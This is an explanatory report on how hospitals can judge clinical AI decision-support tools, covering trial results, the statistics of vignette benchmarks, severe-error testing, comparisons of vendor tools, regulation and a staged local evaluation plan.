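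Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. After adjusting for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the uncertainty ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher. Neither result is good evidence of an effect. The direction changed after adjustment because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the group with the tool and 401 to the group without it.

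The result doesn't rule out a modest benefit. The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, and their estimate of the effect ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. They calculated that detecting modest changes in hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

Two weeks is also too short to capture some benefits. A clinical officer in Nairobi said the tool helped her catch an infant's heart defect, which a specialist confirmed, and that she would otherwise have sent the child home (Michigan Public, 2026). A child like that might have seemed well for the next 14 days. One clinician's recollection can't show how often such cases occur.

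Experts who read 2,000 of the records rated the AI group's notes higher. The odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis and 71% higher for the treatment plan. NIHR Birmingham BRC, one of the research centers involved, reported this finding under the headline *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). But the experts were rating documents, so it is hard to tell better decisions from better notes, as in the earlier study.

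Unlike Penda earlier, the researchers did not use incentives to encourage clinicians to use the tool, which may have weakened its effect. Some clinicians in the control group may also have used the tool in the earlier study, in which Korom and colleagues found that clinicians learned to avoid triggering red warnings. Any such habits would have narrowed the difference between the trial's two groups.

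### What the vignettes could and could not predict

Mwaniki and colleagues collected the models' answers in July and August 2025, after both clinic studies had finished enrolling patients, so the vignette results were not strictly a forecast. They also did not test GPT-4o, the model used in the clinics, and their doctors were medical graduates, not clinical officers. We can still ask whether the vignette results alone would have led a hospital to expect what the clinic studies found.

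In the trial, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the model's outputs that had produced red warnings. It rated 91.8% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. This is close to the mostly sound advice that the high vignette ratings would suggest, but the panel did not check how many problems the model had failed to flag.

The vignettes could not show what clinicians would do with the advice. In practice, they followed it fully in 19.5% of the reviewed cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. Neglecting good advice was a much more common problem in these clinics than trusting bad advice. The panel considered 716 of the 1,000 decisions unjustified. In at least 439 of these, a clinician did not fully follow advice that the panel had rated as safe, even if the 716 include every case of doubtful advice and every case of full compliance.

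Despite its high ratings for agreement with guidelines, the tool also did not improve performance on some of the most routine guideline tasks. Among patients with a fever, 76% in the AI group and 79% in the control group received antibiotics, and the tool did not increase correct use of the drugs. In both groups, only about 5% to 6% of patients identified as at risk of diabetes were tested for it. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that giving antibiotics for fever may be too ingrained for the tool to change, which recalls the doctors in China and India who knew the right treatment but did not provide it.

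The tool's effect on visit length was equally hard to predict. In the first study, visits typically lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it. In the trial, the median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups.

Penda's safety reports from the first study contain examples of each kind of loss. In three of the 12 reports, the model could not have helped because the clinician had not recorded the necessary details or the patient had left early. Two others concerned deaths. A young adult in the group without the tool had chest pain and a fast heartbeat, and the model produced several red warnings that the clinician could not see. In the AI group, an infant had vomiting, fever and low oxygen, and the model recommended giving oxygen and rechecking the child's breathing. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw that advice, because the software did not yet display red warnings reliably.

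## What can a hospital conclude from a vignette score?

A hospital choosing a model often has little information beyond a percentage score from a test of a few hundred questions. That score has a margin of error, and it doesn't show how serious the wrong answers were. It also usually describes a model under test conditions, whereas the hospital will buy a product built around a model.

### How precise is 92.7%?

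GPT-6 Astra Pro, the leader on *AusClinBench*, answered 127 of 137 scored questions correctly without seeing the rule. On another 137 questions of the same kind, it would probably have scored a little higher or lower. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true accuracies that are reasonably compatible with the result. Epstein used a version called the Wilson interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

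Here p is the share of correct answers, n is the number of questions, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), fails when p is near 100%. If a model got all 137 questions right, that formula would give an interval of zero width, wrongly implying that the model was certain to be perfect. The Wilson interval would run from 97.3% to 100%.

The Wilson interval for GPT-6 Astra Pro runs from 87.1% to 96.0%. It includes Epstein's 95% pass mark, which is why his verdict was undecided. It also includes his original pass mark of 90%, which he raised after seeing the results of an earlier version, making a fail more likely. With 137 questions, a model needs 131 correct answers for its whole interval to be above 90%, and 136 for it to be above 95%. If GPT-6 Astra Pro kept scoring 92.7%, Epstein would need about 350 questions to show that it falls short of 95%.

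Rankings are just as uncertain. Among the models Epstein tested under the same conditions, the top five scored between 82.2% and 92.7%, but he found no statistically significant difference between any two of them. A hospital that rejected the fifth model for scoring about ten points below the first might be acting on a difference due to chance.

The interval also assumes that the questions are a random draw from the rules Epstein would write about, which may be nothing like the rules a hospital's staff would ask about. It doesn't account for wrong answer keys, answers that change between runs, or the greater chance that the top score among 28 models benefited from luck.

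### Errors too rare for the test to find

If clinicians read a model's answers to 142 questions and find no severe errors, the test still can't rule out a true severe-error rate of up to about 2%. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no severe errors in 142 independent answers is (1 − r)^142, which falls to 5% when r is 2.1%. When no severe errors are found, dividing 3 by the number of answers gives a close approximation of this upper limit.

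At 500 queries a day, a 2.1% rate would mean about ten severe errors daily. The true rate may be far lower, but the test cannot show that. The table gives the highest rate that is still plausible after a test with no severe errors.

| Answers checked, no severe errors | Highest plausible rate | Severe errors at 500 queries a day |
|---|---|---|
| 142 | 2.1% | About 10 a day |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5 a day |
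| 3,000 | 0.1% | One every 2 days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | One every 20 days |

Few hospitals could have clinicians check 3,000 answers before adopting a product, let alone 30,000. A vignette test can therefore show that a model often makes severe errors, but it can't show that such errors are rare enough for a busy service.

### Severe errors and omissions

Average accuracy gives every mistake the same weight. A model that misses ten billing questions gets the same score as one that misses ten warning signs of an emergency. Five of the ten questions that GPT-6 Astra Pro missed were about subsidized medicines, where a mistake may cost a patient money or delay a prescription. Nobody has rated the harm that the wrong answers on *AusClinBench* could cause, so a hospital can't use its results to estimate a rate of severe errors.

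Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, designed a test to measure harm directly. They built its 100 cases, which cover ten specialties, from questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists, altering the details so that nobody could identify the patients. The team listed 4,249 actions that a doctor might take in these cases, and three physicians rated each one from 1 to 9. A 9 meant that omitting the action could cause severe harm, and a 1 meant that taking it could. The team counted an error as severe only if all three physicians gave the action the extreme rating.

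In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised canceling the next dose and urgently referring her to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to reduce the reaction.

The current version of the study covers 20 general and medical models and four clinical tools that search medical literature before answering. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm. More than 80% of these errors were omissions. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

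A hospital cannot use these rates to forecast how many patients a model would hurt, for example by multiplying 2.9% by its daily queries. The rates are calculated as if a doctor followed the answer as a complete plan and added nothing. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their strict automated grader often counted an action as omitted if the answer only implied it. Many omissions were about counseling and follow-up, which a model might reasonably have left to the doctor. The cases were also harder than those in ordinary primary care, since a doctor had found each one puzzling enough to ask a specialist.

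The team also wrote ten variants of each case, for a total of 1,100 tasks. A model that fails one variant tends to fail the others, and the correlation (ρ) between results on the same case was 0.5 to 0.85. By the usual formula for clustered samples, n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), with m = 11 versions of each case, the 1,100 tasks provide about as much information as 120 to 180 independent ones. A hospital should check how many different patients a test describes before it relies on the number of questions.

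Omissions are a particular problem if the hospital's safeguard is a doctor who reads every answer. A doctor may recognize a wrong dose, but to catch an omission they have to think of the missing action themselves. In a randomized experiment, Wu and colleagues gave 101 generalist physicians six cases each. The physicians did better when they could consult GPT-5.4 than with only conventional resources. But they left out many of its good suggestions and still scored lower than many AI systems did alone.

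The physicians also thought of appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had missed. They would have scored higher than GPT-5.4 if they had added all its recommendations to their own plans. This higher score was calculated rather than observed, but it suggests that a doctor and a model can make up for each other's omissions if the doctor seriously considers the model's recommendations.

### The model and the product around it

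A product's score depends on its retrieval as well as its model. On *AusClinBench*, supplying the right guideline clause raised one model's accuracy by 36 points. A product that sometimes fails to retrieve the right clause would get only part of that gain.

A developer's added instructions also affect the score. When Wu and colleagues asked for more complete answers, the general models improved but the clinical tools got worse, probably because the tools already had carefully written instructions of their own. The testing method may matter too. Every product the team tested both by hand and through its programming interface scored lower by hand, although some of the tests took place on different dates, so product updates could explain part of the difference. If a hospital's staff will use the ordinary app, the hospital should test that version.

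A product's score can also go out of date without notice. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) could identify the version of OpenEvidence they tested only by its date, June 15, 2026, because it had no version number. A hospital can't tell from the date whether it would be buying the same product.

### Are clinical tools better than general models?

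Feng and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from Vishwanath and colleagues, whose finding that general models beat OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. The two studies differed in almost every part of their design:

| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' questions | From an organization's ChatGPT service | 620 from OpenEvidence |
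| Graders | 12 physicians at one institution | 149 physicians in 36 states, matched to the question's specialty |
| Marking | Each answer alone, on a four-point scale | Two answers side by side |
| Better rated | General models | OpenEvidence |

In each study, the clinical questions came from the same kind of product that scored highest. Doctors may take different questions to ChatGPT than to OpenEvidence, and companies build their products around what their users ask. This can't fully explain the results, because OpenEvidence also came first on 187 questions from HealthBench, a test that OpenAI developed, although its lead in accuracy was smaller there, at 14 points compared with 25.

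Those points measure which system physicians preferred. Feng and colleagues calculated them by subtracting the share of comparisons that a system lost from the share that it won. When comparing OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, for example, physicians judged OpenEvidence more accurate 45.0% of the time, GPT-5.5 more accurate 14.7% of the time, and the two about equal the rest of the time. A system can win such comparisons and still make dangerous mistakes, so the result can help a hospital choose between products but doesn't show that any of them is safe.

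The physicians typically submitted their ratings in about two minutes, which leaves little time to check facts. Agreement among them was modest, with weighted kappas of 0.23 to 0.38 on four of the five qualities they rated and 0.09 on the fifth, how easy an answer was to verify. Every system won more accuracy comparisons than it lost when its answer was the longer one, so length had some influence. Length probably doesn't explain OpenEvidence's lead over Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose answers were about as long as its own.

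OpenEvidence has challenged the independence of Vishwanath and colleagues' study, but it supplied the questions and ran the survey for Feng and colleagues' study. Feng and colleagues were not affiliated with the company and fixed their analysis in advance. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians OpenEvidence emailed completed the evaluation, and about half of them already had OpenEvidence accounts. Those without accounts also preferred OpenEvidence, but by a smaller margin.

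Other evidence favors the clinical tools, but not conclusively. In Wu and colleagues' study, the four clinical tools made the fewest severe errors, and as a group they outscored the best general models. On the Chinese physicians' benchmark, OpenEvidence led only on the laboratory reports. All these studies tested models older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so the comparison may already have changed.

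Vendors' summaries need particular care. Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in severe errors among the four clinical tools they tested. Yet Mullie (2026), in *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study*, announced that his company's tool had beaten its rivals on that test, and AMBOSS, which sells another of the tools, described its product as "leading the field" on it. A hospital choosing between the tools would learn more by trying them on a hundred of its own clinicians' questions than from either announcement.

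### What regulators and accreditors ask for

In the United States, a product's legal status depends mainly on what it is intended to do. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued on January 29, explains when software for clinicians falls outside the legal definition of a medical device. The software must meet all four of these conditions:

- It does not analyze medical images, or signals such as heart tracings.
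- It displays or analyzes medical information, which can include clinical guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets that professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

None of these conditions sets a minimum accuracy. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, software that meets all four can be sold without prior FDA review. A tool that shows doctors its guideline sources may therefore reach a hospital even though the FDA never examined its error rate. The exemption doesn't cover a chatbot that advises patients, because it fails the third condition.

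The fourth condition depends on doctors reviewing the basis for the advice. Showing the source helps a doctor catch a misquoted guideline, but it helps less with an omission, because there is no recommendation to check.

The FDA is still deciding how to regulate devices that use generative AI. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper asking for views on risk, testing before sale and monitoring afterward (FDA, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) says the paper judges risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. That approach fits the evidence on vignettes better than a single pass mark would, because a score that is acceptable for a tool that suggests reading could be too low for one that orders drugs.

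The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that groups representing healthcare providers want the FDA to hold developers responsible for safety and performance. The groups argue that developers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. That is fair for the underlying model, but a developer can't easily find out how a product behaves with one hospital's records and protocols.

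European and British rules also require more than test scores. The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment decisions in class IIa or higher, depending on the harm a wrong decision could cause. An outside body must assess devices in those classes before they go on sale. In England, the National Health Service's safety standard DCB0160 requires the organization that deploys the software to keep a log of hazards and have a qualified clinician oversee the safety work.

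In September 2025, the Joint Commission, the largest hospital accreditor in the US, published voluntary guidance with the Coalition for Health AI. It advises hospitals to find out how an AI tool was tested, check that it suits their own patients, and keep monitoring it in use.

### A minimum standard for the model

Epstein proposes adding a test of the model itself. Australia's medicines regulator requires certain low-risk medicines to contain only ingredients on a permitted list. He suggests treating language models like those ingredients, so that a clinical product could use any model that reached a minimum accuracy on local rules and stayed below a maximum rate of confident errors.

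The FDA's discussion paper raises the idea that developers of general models could voluntarily give the agency confidential information about them, which it could consult when reviewing a device built on one. Unlike Epstein's related idea, this would not set a pass mark. In Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026), the lawyer Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc compares the arrangement to how a gel capsule maker can tell the agency what is in the capsule without telling the drug company.

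A pass mark could rule out models that haven't learned a country's rules, but it would have to be low. A weak model with good retrieval may be safer than a stronger one with an outdated guideline library, and a strict standard for the model alone would exclude the safer product. Epstein accepts that a pass mark could not replace testing the product. He adds that it would need independently reviewed answer keys, a body to hold the secret questions and retest models, and a threshold set before anyone sees the results. His benchmark doesn't yet meet those conditions. He also discloses that his consultancy could sell advice on checking clinical AI, so he may benefit from the attention.

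### Loosening supervision in Utah

A pilot in Utah shows how a regulator can gradually give a system more independence. Since October 5, 2026, an AI from Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as *Becker's Hospital Review* reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews each decision after it is made for patients 101 to 500, and then reviews only a weekly sample.

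By the arithmetic above, if the AI made no serious errors in 100 patients, its true rate of serious errors could still plausibly be as high as about 3%, or 0.6% if it made none in 500. That uncertainty may be acceptable here because the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Those samples would be far too small for a system that prescribed blood thinners.

### An order of evidence for a hospital

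A hospital could collect evidence in five stages, starting with the cheapest and safest.

The first is a set of local vignettes, which clinicians write from the hospital's current guidelines and use to test the actual product. These can reveal outdated rules, another country's thresholds, and advice to use drugs or scans that the hospital doesn't have. Two clinicians should agree on each answer key, and the product should answer each question several times. A bad result is more informative than a good one, because ten serious errors in 100 questions would be enough to reject a product, while a perfect score would only justify moving to the next stage.

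The second stage uses past patient records, which can show whether the product finds the problem without a question to guide it and whether it adapts the guideline to the patient. In the British study of medication reviews, most failures were failures to adapt the guideline to the patient. Reviewers should write down their own judgment before they see the product's answer. The sample should include ordinary patients as well as difficult ones so that the hospital can learn how often the product raises unnecessary concerns.

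In the third stage, the product runs silently on live records, with its answers hidden from the staff treating those patients. This can catch problems that don't show up in finished records, such as a test result that arrives after the product has given its advice. It also shows how many warnings staff would face each day. At 500 queries a day, the product would produce 3,000 answers in six days. Checking them all at five minutes each would take 250 hours, so most hospitals would have to check a sample. The sample should include cases in which the product raised no concern, because omissions would otherwise go unnoticed. The hospital also has to decide in advance what reviewers should do if they find that a current patient is in danger.

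Only supervised use, the fourth stage, can show what clinicians do with the advice. They may follow bad recommendations or, as often happened in the Nairobi clinics, fail to act on good ones. The hospital should introduce the product to some teams before others, so that it can compare the teams' decisions and patient outcomes over the same period. Few hospitals have enough patients for this comparison to detect a change in rare harms, so staff also need an easy way to report individual errors.

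The last stage, monitoring, continues for as long as the hospital uses the product. Garcia and colleagues note that an automated grader could reveal a decline in performance sooner than occasional planned reviews, though someone has to check the grader first. The hospital should also repeat its local vignettes whenever the vendor changes the model or a guideline body changes a recommendation, and its contract should require the vendor to announce model changes. When NICE revised its diabetes advice in February 2026, an English hospital would have had to rewrite its answer key for first-line treatment, and a product that had passed in January could then have failed without any change to its software.
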